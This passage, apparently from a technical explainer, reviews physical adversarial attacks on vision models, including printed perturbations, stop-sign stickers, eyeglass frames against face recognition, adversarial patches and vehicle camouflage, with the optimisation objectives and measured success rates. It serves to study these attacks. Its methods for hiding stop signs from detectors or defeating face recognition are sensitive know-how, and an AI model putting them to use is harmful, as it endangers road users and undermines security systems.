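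These figures are less exact than they look, for two reasons. First, the fast method left about a third of the files correctly labelled, so each of its average-case rates is based on only about 35 to 50 images. Second, photography causes some errors even without an attack. Among the prefiltered images for the least-likely-class method at 2/255, the network recognised every clean file but only 92.2% of the clean photographs. If photography removed a perturbation completely, the rate would therefore be about 92%, not 100%. The measured rate was 93.1%, so nothing of the attack was left at that bound.

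Kurakin and colleagues also tested some of the prints on a phone app with a different classifier, whose weights they had not used in the attack. The app recognised a clean photograph of a washing machine and mislabelled the adversarial versions.

### Why the strongest digital attacks survived worst

The least-likely-class method, which is iterative, was easily the best attack at 16/255 when the classifier received the image files directly, but the worst when the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues attributed the difference to the subtlety of iterative perturbations. The fast method computes its direction only once, from the original image, but the later steps of an iterative attack depend on the exact pixel values that the earlier ones produced. The iterative perturbation is also finer, and many of its values can end up well short of the bound. A small disturbance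 to every pixel can undo a perturbation that relies on thousands of values being right in relation to each other.

The prefiltered images support this explanation. They represent an attacker who tests each file in advance and prints only the best. The team kept an image only if the network labelled the clean version correctly, gave the adversarial version a wrong label with at least 80% confidence, and left the correct label out of its top five guesses. These images survived better with the fast method, as one would expect, but with the basic iterative method the destruction rate at 16/255 rose from 40.4% for unfiltered images to 60.0%. An iterative attack seems to reach very high confidence through fine adjustments that a camera destroys, so an attacker who selects files by the network's confidence before printing may be selecting the most fragile ones.

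A more recent experiment found a similar mismatch between models instead of between attacks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, printed and scanned 500 blank ballot bubbles with L-infinity perturbations meant to make them look filled in to a classifier. They used an ordinary laser printer and scanner. At 16/255, all six models mislabelled every digital file. After printing and scanning, the accuracies were:

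| Model | Accuracy after printing and scanning, 16/255 |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a simple linear classifier) | 0% |
| CaiT | 13.6% |
| Twins | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 96.2% |
| SimpleCNN | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 100% |

ResNet-20 was one of the easiest models to fool digitally, with an accuracy of 0% at only 4/255. CaiT resisted every digital attack up to 8/255, yet it was far more vulnerable to printed attacks. A larger bound usually helped the printed attack, as it had in 2016. On the support vector machine, accuracy after printing was 98.4% at 4/255, 22.6% at 8/255 and 0% at 16/255. For Twins, however, it stayed at about 84% from 4/255 to 64/255. Some of the attacks' lost effectiveness may be due to a denoising network that cleaned each scan before classification. The attacks did not account for this network, which could have removed perturbations along with the printing noise.

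### Stop signs at two distances

A scanner always captures the page from the same position, and the phone in 2016 stayed close to one position, but a camera on a car moves. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested whether perturbed stop signs would still work as adversarial examples when the viewing distance changed, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*.

They photographed 180 stop signs from a car and attacked cropped pictures of the signs with the fast method, an iterative method and L-BFGS, an optimiser that looks for a small perturbation without a fixed bound. They perturbed 100 signs against YOLO, an object detector (a model that locates and names the objects in a picture), and 30 signs against a traffic-sign classifier. For the fast method they used a bound of 51/255, far above the usual ones, to make the attack more likely to succeed. They printed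 the signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and ran YOLO on all the photographs. Real stop signs are much larger than A4, so these distances correspond to a few metres on the road.

| Perturbation made against | Attack | Signs detected at 0.5 m | Signs detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | None (clean prints) | 65% | 28% | | |
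| YOLO | Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| YOLO | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | None (clean prints) | 67% | 30% | | |
| Classifier | Fast | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The iterative attack on YOLO more than halved the number of signs detected at 0.5 m but made almost no difference at 1.5 m. Its destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% between the two distances.

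The fast method's perturbations against the classifier were an exception. Their destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 m to 22% at 1.5 m, although the attack had not used YOLO. Lu and colleagues noticed that these patterns were coarser than the ones made against YOLO and so easier to see from a distance. They concluded that a perturbation works best at some particular distance, not necessarily the closest.

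This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. YOLO missed most of the clean prints at 1.5 m, and the published rates are consistent with counting only the signs whose clean print it detected at the same distance. If so, the iterative attack's rates are 21 of 65 signs and 24 of 28, and the reverse result is 14 of 20 against 2 of 9. The attack on YOLO was also crude. It pushed all of the detector's outputs towards zero, including many unrelated to stop signs, and the team acknowledged that this probably weakened the attack.

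They then printed two of the signs and their adversarial versions at poster size, fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign, and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen recording two frames per second. In one drive, YOLO labelled a perturbed sign a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right. The team attributed even those two errors to low resolution and the detector's ordinary mistakes, and argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. But in the laboratory, with the camera about 20 cm from a poster, YOLO consistently called a perturbed stop sign a toilet from one angle.

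The 2016 and 2017 experiments are fairly consistent with each other. Some norm-bounded perturbations still work without adaptation when viewed straight on and close up, but most stop working when the view changes. The evidence on changing views comes from one detector and from perturbations that were each computed for a single picture. Neither team tried optimising a perturbation over many views, a method used in later attacks on real objects.

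### What the printer and the camera change

The printer usually alters an adversarial pattern, and the camera's lens, sensor and software then alter it further. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) criticises work of this kind for assuming that the camera passes the pattern on intact.

A printer can produce only some of the colours that a file can specify. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The printed colours were also about 46% less vivid on average.

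Printing also limits the shades of grey, because a laser printer has only black toner and imitates grey with a pattern of dots. Mahmood and colleagues printed at 1,200 dots per inch and scanned at 200, so each scanned pixel covered 6 × 6 = 36 possible dots. If each dot is either black or white, a pixel can have only 37 shades, in steps of about 7/255, so a perturbation of 4/255 is slightly more than half a step.

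Uniform changes in colour do less harm to adversarial images than blur, noise or JPEG compression. Kurakin and colleagues used software to apply one distortion at a time to 1,000 images attacked at 16/255. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial images from the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% from the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the images from the iterative attacks.

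A lens blurs an image by mixing the light from neighbouring points. A cropped photograph also rarely lines up with the original pixel grid, so software has to resample it, estimating each new pixel from several old ones. Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) measured these effects separately on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*. They printed and scanned an image to see what distortions occurred, then imitated each one in software. Before distortion, the network misclassified all 10,000 adversarial digits, which were made with the fast method, so its accuracy on them afterwards is in effect a destruction rate.

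| Distortion | Accuracy on adversarial digits | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.0% |
| Slight noise | 28.4% | 99.0% |
| Blur of about one pixel | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| Shift of one pixel to the right | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Crop to 27 by 27 pixels and enlarge again | 78.3% | 98.4% |
| All four | 79.7% | 97.7% |

The perturbations were easy to destroy because the attack had raised the bound for each digit only until the network made a mistake. But the one-pixel shift still shows that even a perfect copy of a perturbation can fail if it lands one pixel to the side. The shift moves the perturbation along with the digit and leaves nearly every value intact, yet most of the errors disappear. This happens because the network groups neighbouring pixels in fixed blocks, and the shift puts the same values into different blocks. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2016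 printing experiment in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* and named printing distortion as the main obstacle and misaligned pixels as a further likely cause.

**Sensor noise.** In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds with a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. The largest change to any single value between consecutive pictures averaged about 75/255 and was never below 33/255. Two photographs of the same scene are therefore normally well outside each other's L-infinity ball at 8/255 or even 16/255. But the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change in the frame, so it is a poor guide to how much a typical pixel changes. Random changes also tend to cancel out inside a classifier, which may be why noise did the least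 damage to the digits.

An attack usually computes fractional pixel values, which have to be rounded to fit an image file. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rounding rarely matters for the fast method with changes of about 26/255, but it can't be ignored for much smaller perturbations. Some iterative attacks stop as soon as they cross the border between two labels, and *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding can push such an image back to the correct side. An attacker can round the file and check that it still fools the model before printing it, but the camera will round again, starting from different values.

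JPEG compression saves space partly by discarding fine detail that people barely notice, and a small perturbation may consist largely of such detail. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked the classifier OverFeat with the fast method. At a bound of 1/255, the network's average probability for its original label fell from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compressing the adversarial images raised it to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression hardly helped.

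They also tested whether any change of the same size would restore the original label. They shuffled the changes that JPEG had made to each image among its pixels and added them back. This did not restore the label, so the benefit of JPEG depends on which values it changes, and not only on how much it changes them. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit mainly to the loss of high-frequency content, meaning patterns that alternate over a few pixels.

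### How distance removes a fine pattern

Moving the camera back also removes fine detail, and the amount is easy to calculate. Take an illustrative camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view. An object of width L at distance d, near the centre of the picture, is

width in pixels = f × L ÷ d

pixels wide, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. For this camera f = 960 ÷ tan 30°, or about 1,663. A sign 0.75 m wide is therefore about 125 pixels wide at 10 m and 31 pixels wide at 40 m.

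At 10 m each pixel covers about 6 mm of the sign. Suppose an attacker prints a chequerboard of 6 mm squares, alternately 8/255 lighter and 8/255 darker than the original. If the squares line up with the pixels, the camera at 10 m records the whole perturbation. At 40 m each pixel covers 24 mm, or 4 × 4 = 16 squares, of which eight are lighter and eight darker:

(8 × 8/255 − 8 × 8/255) ÷ 16 = 0

A chequerboard perturbation disappears when each camera pixel averages 16 squares, however good the printer and camera are. Computed perturbations are less regular. If the squares were lighter or darker at random, their average would typically be a quarter of the original change, or about 2/255. At 40 m, 24 mm squares would keep their full strength if they lined up with the pixels, and larger squares would not need to line up so exactly.

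Lu and colleagues tripled the distance from 0.5 m to 1.5 m, so each pixel in the farther photograph averaged the area covered by about nine pixels in the nearer one. This explains how a coarse pattern could survive the added distance better than a fine one. It doesn't explain why the coarse pattern worked better at 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, which must be related to how YOLO responds to patterns of different sizes.

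Designers of physical attacks now build this limit into the optimisation. Shrestha and colleagues designed a printed square to go on the roof of a vehicle seen from the air. It was 2 m wide and made up of 256 by 256 coloured cells. At the intended altitude, each camera pixel covered 5.6 cm, or about seven cells in each direction, so they blurred the design at every optimisation step to prevent the attack from relying on detail the camera could not record.

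Coarse, highly visible patterns also become less effective with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested a printed patch photographed with a recent phone. The detector's average precision, a combined score for finding objects and placing them correctly, rose from 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 m.

In December 2017, three members of the stop-sign team tested the effect of resolution directly in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They added tiny perturbations to ten single images, and the detector Faster R-CNN missed the object in all ten. When they halved the resolution of each image and enlarged it again, the detector found all ten objects. They did the same to stop-sign patterns that they had optimised over many video frames. With one of these patterns, the detector still found only 8 of 110 signs, but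 the pattern had changed the sign conspicuously.

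## What did attacks on real objects need in order to work?

The stop-sign pattern that still fooled a detector at half resolution came from an attack on many video frames at once. Attacks on single pictures had mostly failed when the camera moved. The standard way to attack many views together is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.

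### Optimising over many views

EOT modifies the usual attack on one image. In that attack, the attacker picks a wrong label y′ and looks for an altered image x′ that makes the label as probable as possible:

maximise log P(y′ | x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

Here P(y′ | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. The formula assumes that the classifier receives x′ exactly. With a camera in between, it receives t(x′), where t is a transformation such as a rotation, a change in brightness or added noise. The attacker can't know t in advance but can guess a range T of likely transformations and maximise the average over it:

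maximise E[log P(y′ | t(x′))] subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

E is the average over transformations drawn at random from T, and d is any measure of the distance between two images. The limit has changed along with the objective and now applies to the average difference between what the classifier would receive with and without the perturbation. This matters when x is the paint on an object and t(x) is a picture of it, because a limit on changes to the paint would not determine how different the object looks.

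In practice, Athalye and colleagues replaced the limit with a penalty, subtracting λ × d from the objective. A larger λ gives a less visible perturbation. For d they used the L2 norm in LAB, a colour space where equal distances look roughly equal to people. At each step, the attack draws some random transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves x′ in the average direction. The penalty discourages a large average distance but doesn't strictly limit it, so any one photograph of the result may fall outside a given norm ball.

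The row of four pixels from the earlier example shows what the averaging does. The classifier there had the weights (4, −1, 1, −2) and made a mistake if its total rose by more than 3ε. Suppose the attacker paints the four spots, but the camera is sometimes one pixel off, so that each spot lands on the next pixel and the last spot wraps round to the first. The spots then meet the weights (−1, 1, −2, 4). The average of the two sets of weights is (1.5, 0, −0.5, 1), and a pattern that follows these signs is ε(1, −1, −1, 1). (The sign of the second entry makes no difference to the average.)

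| Pattern | Change in the total, camera in place | Change in the total, camera one pixel off |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image attack, ε(1, −1, 1, −1) | +8ε | −8ε |
| EOT, ε(1, −1, −1, 1) | +2ε | +4ε |

The single-image pattern is the strongest possible for the first view, but in the second view it pushes the classifier away from the mistake. The EOT pattern pushes towards the mistake in both views, but 2ε is below the threshold, so the pattern would have to be more than 1.5 times as strong to work in both. Athalye and colleagues report the same trade-off for real networks, where a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

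They first tested EOT on flat images. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose a wrong label at random and optimised a perturbation to survive resizing, shifting, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, changes in brightness and random noise. They then applied 1,000 new random transformations to each perturbed image. On average, Inception v3 gave the attacker's label to 96.4% of the transformed images and the correct label to 0.9%. It labelled 70.0% of the original photographs correctly after they were transformed, so the transformations alone can't explain the errors.

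### Rendering a turtle

For a solid object, x is the texture, a flat image that a graphics program wraps around a 3D shape, and t turns the texture into a picture. If the pose, the lighting and the camera are fixed, a simple renderer computes

t(x) = Mx + b

Each pixel is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant. Each row of the matrix M contains the weights for one pixel, and b contains the background. The attack can also use M to convert g, the gradient of the objective with respect to the picture, into Mᵀg, the gradient with respect to the texture. A spot on the far side of the object contributes to no pixel, so its gradient for that view is zero. M and b change with every pose, so the attack recomputes them for each view it samples.

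A single coat of paint offers too few free choices to produce a specified perturbation in every photograph. EOT instead chooses the paint so that the classifier makes the intended mistake in as many views as possible, and the pixel changes in each view are whatever that paint produces.

Athalye and colleagues made 200 adversarial textures, 20 for each of ten 3D models. In random poses, the classifier gave the attacker's label 83.4% of the time on average, although the rate varied a lot between textures. The mean perturbation distance per pixel was about a hundred times larger than for flat images (5.9 × 10⁻³ compared with 5.6 × 10⁻⁵). These distances are in LAB units, so they can't be compared with a bound like 8/255. The ratio also doesn't isolate the effect of the third dimension, because the team used one value of λ for all the flat images but tried several for the objects.

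The team then had two objects, a turtle and a baseball, printed in colour. Colours varied between prints, so the team treated printing errors as another random transformation. During optimisation, each colour channel could be multiplied by anything from 0.7 to 1.3 and shifted by up to 38/255, and the lighting could halve or double. These changes are large compared with benchmark bounds, but they affect the whole object evenly, and in the 2016 printing experiment, uniform changes in brightness and contrast did little harm to most attacks.

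They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving the camera up and down:

| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59 | 31 | 10 |

Inception v3 always recognised the unperturbed prints. Many of the wrong labels other than the target were close to it, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle. The experiment shows that such objects exist, but it is weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed, because it covers only two objects and the photographers chose the viewpoints by hand.

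Adversarial examples made with EOT are also not guaranteed to work in conditions outside the range T. If T is too wide, no solution exists. No adversarial example can still work, for instance, after a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

### Patterns that a printer and a camera can carry

Averaging over views doesn't help if the printer can't produce the pattern. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured this problem for face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the network and first let the attack change every pixel of a face. It succeeded on every image, with an average change of 1.7 on the scale from 0 to 255. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times as large as the perturbation. They concluded that an attacker who somehow transferred the pattern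 to a real face would still be unlikely to fool the system.

One attack changed only a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of a 224 by 224 image and could take any colour. Because glasses move on a face, the attack optimised one pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer, shifting the frames by up to three pixels and tilting them by up to four degrees at each step. This is similar to expectation over transformation (EOT), but uses a narrow range of frontal views.

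Two penalties kept the pattern printable and visible to a camera. One is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

where r is the pattern and the sum runs over its pixels. A fine chequerboard has a high total variation, since every pixel differs from its neighbours, while a few large patches of colour have a low one. The penalty therefore favours the coarse patterns that survive when a lens or a greater distance averages neighbouring points.

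The other penalty is the non-printability score. For a pixel of colour c it is

NPS(c) = the product of |c − p| over all printable colours p

If c is a printable colour, one of the factors is zero and so is the score. The score is high only if c is far from all the colours the printer can make. To find those colours, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. They also recorded how the printer altered each colour, so that they could request the colour that would print closest to the one they wanted.

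Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 US cents a pair. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. Each trial below is one photograph.

| Wearer | Network | Not recognised as themselves | Recognised as a chosen other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people | 100% | 88% |
| B | 10 people | 97% | 88% |
| C | 10 people | 80% | 16% |
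| A | 143 people | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 people | 100% | 16% |
| C | 143 people | 100% | 100% |

Avoiding recognition was easier than impersonating a particular person, as one would expect, because any wrong answer counts. Wearer C's results on the smaller network came from larger frames, which covered 10% of the image. The standard frames did not fool that network in any photograph, perhaps because C was the only person wearing glasses in its training pictures. The impersonation rates also depend on accepting the network's top answer, however low its confidence. When the team required a minimum confidence, A's rate fell from 88% to 48% and B's fell to 75%.

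### Stickers on stop signs

A road sign is a harder target than a face in a room, because the camera approaches from far away and the background keeps changing. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, also pointed out that a digital perturbation can be too faint for a camera's sensor to pick up, so the camera sets a limit on how subtle an attack can be. Their method combined averaging over views with the printability score and a mask:

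minimise λ‖m·δ‖ + NPS + the average over photographs xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(m·δ)), y′)

The mask m is 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 everywhere else, so the background never changes. The loss J falls as the classifier's output moves towards the attacker's label y′. Tᵢ rotates and resizes the pattern to match the sign's position in photograph i. The first term penalises the norm of the perturbation, but it is only one of several terms and sets no fixed bound.

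The images xᵢ included real photographs, taken at different distances and angles and in different light, and synthetic variations. Eykholt and colleagues argued that purely synthetic transformations may miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing so many photographs takes a lot of work, and that the approach does not obviously extend to solid objects. The turtle worked with a crude synthetic model of printing and light, so real photographs are evidently not essential, though neither study compared the two approaches on the same object.

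The team first attacked the whole surface of the sign to decide where the stickers should go. They penalised the L1 norm of the perturbation (the sum of all absolute changes), which tends to concentrate it in a few places. They then drew a mask shaped like graffiti or abstract art over those places and optimised again inside it with an L2 penalty.

They tested the signs in two ways:

1. In the stationary test, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) and up to 60 degrees off to the side.
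2. In the drive-by test, they fixed a phone in a car, began filming about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign, and drove towards it on a straight track at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). They classified every tenth frame.

An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the exact label the attacker wanted and had recognised a clean sign under the same conditions. The target label was a 45 mph speed limit for the first classifier, LISA-CNN, and a speed limit of 80 for the second, GTSRB-CNN.

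| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success per stationary photograph | Success per drive-by frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign, with a subtle pattern | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | |
| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with art stickers a confidence of 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for "stop". There were only 15 photographs per attack, so one changed answer moves the stationary rate by almost seven percentage points. Frames from the same drive are similar, so they are far from independent trials.

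The cropping matters more for interpreting the results. Both classifiers are designed for images that contain only a sign, and the team cropped every image by hand to match the pictures used in the optimisation. A car would have to find the sign itself, and its crop would be less exact. When the team tested the art stickers with partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the rate of intended errors fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, which could be dangerous even when the label wasn't the intended one.

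The stickers also caused Inception v3, a general-purpose classifier, to misclassify household objects. It classified a microwave oven with one sticker on it as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs. It classified a coffee mug with a sticker as a cash machine in 10 of 14, and most of the attack's failures were at the greater distances.

### Attacking a detector that has to find the sign

A detector searches the whole picture, so nobody has to crop it by hand. It is also harder to fool than a classifier, because an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must suppress it in every box the detector proposes. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) attacked YOLO v2, which divides a picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. The attack therefore used the highest stop-sign probability in any box as the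 loss, and minimised it until it fell below the detection threshold.

The method needed two other changes. The early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, so the team placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. The norm penalty had produced pixelated patterns that worked less well as the camera moved away, so the team replaced it with total variation, and the attack then worked from farther away. At least in this case, keeping the norm small conflicted with keeping the pattern visible to a distant camera.

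They filmed the altered signs indoors and outdoors, starting 30 feet (9 m) away and stopping when the sign left the picture. They ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, a detector that the attack had not used. Each video frame counts as one trial, and the attack succeeds if the detector finds no stop sign in it.

| Detector and setting | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
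| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

These results contrast with Lu and colleagues' 2017 finding that perturbed stop signs rarely fooled YOLO when the distance changed. Their patterns were computed for single pictures, whereas the later ones were optimised for many positions and made to look smooth. The comparison isn't exact, since the two teams used different versions of YOLO and different sizes of sign. The rates also include every frame in which the detector missed the sign, even if it would have missed a clean one.

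The attack got weaker outdoors, and much weaker on a detector it hadn't been designed for. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that poor light, long distances and sharp angles hid the details of the pattern, leaving only the sign's shape, colour and lettering visible. They suggested that an attacker would then have to alter those features, for example by attaching something to the sign's edge to change its outline.

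A preliminary experiment tested the reverse attack, using stickers designed to make YOLO v2 detect them as stop signs. When several copies were placed on an office wall and a cupboard, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video.

### Giving up the small bound

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement of a small or hidden change altogether. Their patch doesn't need to be on the object either. The attack optimises a single printed pattern p to work in any picture:

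maximise E[log P(y′ | A(p, x, l, t))]

The operation A applies a transformation t to the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, and then pastes it into image x at location l. The objective averages over images as well as locations and transformations, so the attacker does not need to know anything about the scene. It is the EOT objective without the distance term.

In the team's demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. But their published success rates come from patches pasted into image files, with 400 test images for each patch size. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, did much worse than the optimised patches, so the presence of a second object doesn't fully explain the effect. The printed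 patch had some effect on a phone app whose model they hadn't attacked, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. They thought this weaker result might be because they hadn't optimised the patch for printing.

Changes like these lie far outside the usual norm balls. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 colour image, or 7,500 values. Shifting all of them by half the range gives an L-infinity norm of about 128/255 and an L2 norm of about 43, as calculated earlier. The first is 32 times the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255, and the second is about 14 times an L2 bound of 3. To fit inside that L2 bound, the sticker could change each value by only 3 ÷ √7,500, or about 9/255, which is less than half the average error that Sharif and colleagues measured when they printed and scanned a pattern. A shift of half the range is more than five times that error, so the pattern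 remains recognisable after printing.

A sticker's norm also depends on how far away the camera is. Doubling the distance cuts the number of pixels the sticker covers to a quarter, which halves its L2 norm, but its L-infinity norm stays about the same as long as the camera can resolve the colours. At 14 times the original distance, the sticker would be about three and a half pixels wide and would just about fit within an L2 bound of 3, but its L-infinity norm would still be 32 times the L-infinity bound.

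A sticker may be no more powerful than a faint change to the whole image. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used, the effect on the classifier's weighted sum is proportional to the size of each change times the number of values changed. If the weights under the sticker are typical, changing 5% of the values by 128/255 has the same effect as changing all of them by about 6/255, which is between the common benchmark bounds of 4/255 and 8/255. The sticker concentrates this effect in fewer, larger changes that a printer can make and a camera can record from many positions.

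The attacker loses invisibility. A small norm was supposed to ensure that people wouldn't notice the change and that the correct label would stay the same. The label does stay the same for these objects, since a person can still read a stop sign with stickers on it and recognise a colleague in odd glasses. They are therefore still adversarial examples, but not norm-bounded ones. Because people could notice the changes, the researchers tried to make them plausible. Eykholt and colleagues imitated graffiti because drivers are used to seeing it, and Sharif and colleagues chose glasses because a wearer could blame any failure on chance. Brown and colleagues argued that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that people who do see a patch might take it for art.

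Patch attacks can also use a norm to disguise the patch. Brown and colleagues proposed keeping the patch within an L-infinity bound of a chosen starting picture, and in their experiments they kept it close to a tie-dye pattern in L2 distance. Such a bound limits how far the patch differs from the chosen picture, but not how much the patch changes the scene. Other researchers have tried to keep the change to the scene small while still optimising it for a camera.

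### Camouflage and patches in 2025 and 2026

More recent attacks use the same ingredients, but mostly aim to make the pattern harder to notice or to make it work against more models. In *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues put the pattern in a thin ring around the edge of a traffic sign, leaving the symbol in the middle clear. The ring covered less than 10% of the image on average. The attack averaged its loss over four random transformations at each step and penalised colours that didn't match the sign's surroundings. They write that physical attacks typically need substantially larger perturbations than digital ones.

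They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a recent phone from 0.5 m to 1.5 m away and up to 15 degrees off to the side. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of the photographs on the network it was designed for and in 43.3% to 51.7% on three others. All four networks recognised the clean printouts. Lu and colleagues tested the same distances in 2017 and found that most single-image attacks failed at 1.5 m. In this test too, the success rate fell as the camera moved back. The team chose samples that had transferred well between networks in digital tests, which may have raised the success rates.

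In 2018, attacks often failed on models that the attacker couldn't inspect, with outdoor success rates on Faster R-CNN of only 40.2% and 18.9%. A common remedy is to optimise one pattern against several models at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) did this with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting each detector's weight during the optimisation. On MS-COCO image files, the patch reduced the mean average precision of three detectors to 28%, compared with 54% for a plain grey patch in the same place. One of the three, SSD, wasn't used in the optimisation, and its score fell from 57% to 32%.

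The grey patch is a useful control because it separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the object. The evidence for the physical world is weaker, because Zhu and colleagues showed example pictures of patches on trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and of printed patches in real scenes, but gave no success rates for either.

In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (May 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues designed a camouflage pattern for a whole car to attack detectors from all sides. They optimised the car's texture against four detectors in the CARLA driving simulator, with cameras 5 to 40 m away, all around the car and up to 50 degrees above it. They started from random noise, and their objective did not keep the texture close to ordinary car paint. To keep the attack from relying on a few spots, they hid random parts of the texture at each step.

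For the physical test, they printed the pattern on film and applied it to a 1:18 scale model car. Each trial was one image, and the attack succeeded if the detector's confidence in the car was below 50%.

| Detectors | Success in simulation | Success on the scale model |
|---|---|---|
| The four used in the attack | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Other vision transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |

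The pattern worked at least as well on detectors the attack had not used as on the four it had. Smoothness again mattered. When the team removed the total-variation penalty, success rates in simulation fell by 13 to 14 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the loss of fine detail as the camera's distance and angle change, which had also caused many of the perturbations computed for single images to fail.

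The loss of about ten points between the simulator and the scale model is small, but the scale model is an easier test than a road. A 1:18 model about 56 cm from the camera looks as large as a full-size car at 10 m, but the test leaves out the traffic, the motion and the 10 m of air. The definition of success is also fairly generous. A car that scores 40% counts as hidden here, whereas a stop sign had to score below the 10% threshold that Eykholt and colleagues set for YOLO v2 in their 2018 tests.

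## Can a perturbation stay within a small bound and still work through a camera?

The turtles, stickers and car camouflage worked through a camera partly because they changed the scene far more than a benchmark norm bound allows. In 2024, Xu and colleagues kept the change small, but printed and photographed the image after every step of the attack and used the photograph to compute the next step. An ordinary attack computes the whole perturbation from an image file and prints only the final result.

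### Gradients through a real printer and camera

Let d stand for everything that happens to the file before it reaches the classifier, which here means printing, photographing and cropping. The classifier receives d(x + δ), and the attacker wants the loss on that photograph to rise. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker needs is

Dᵀg

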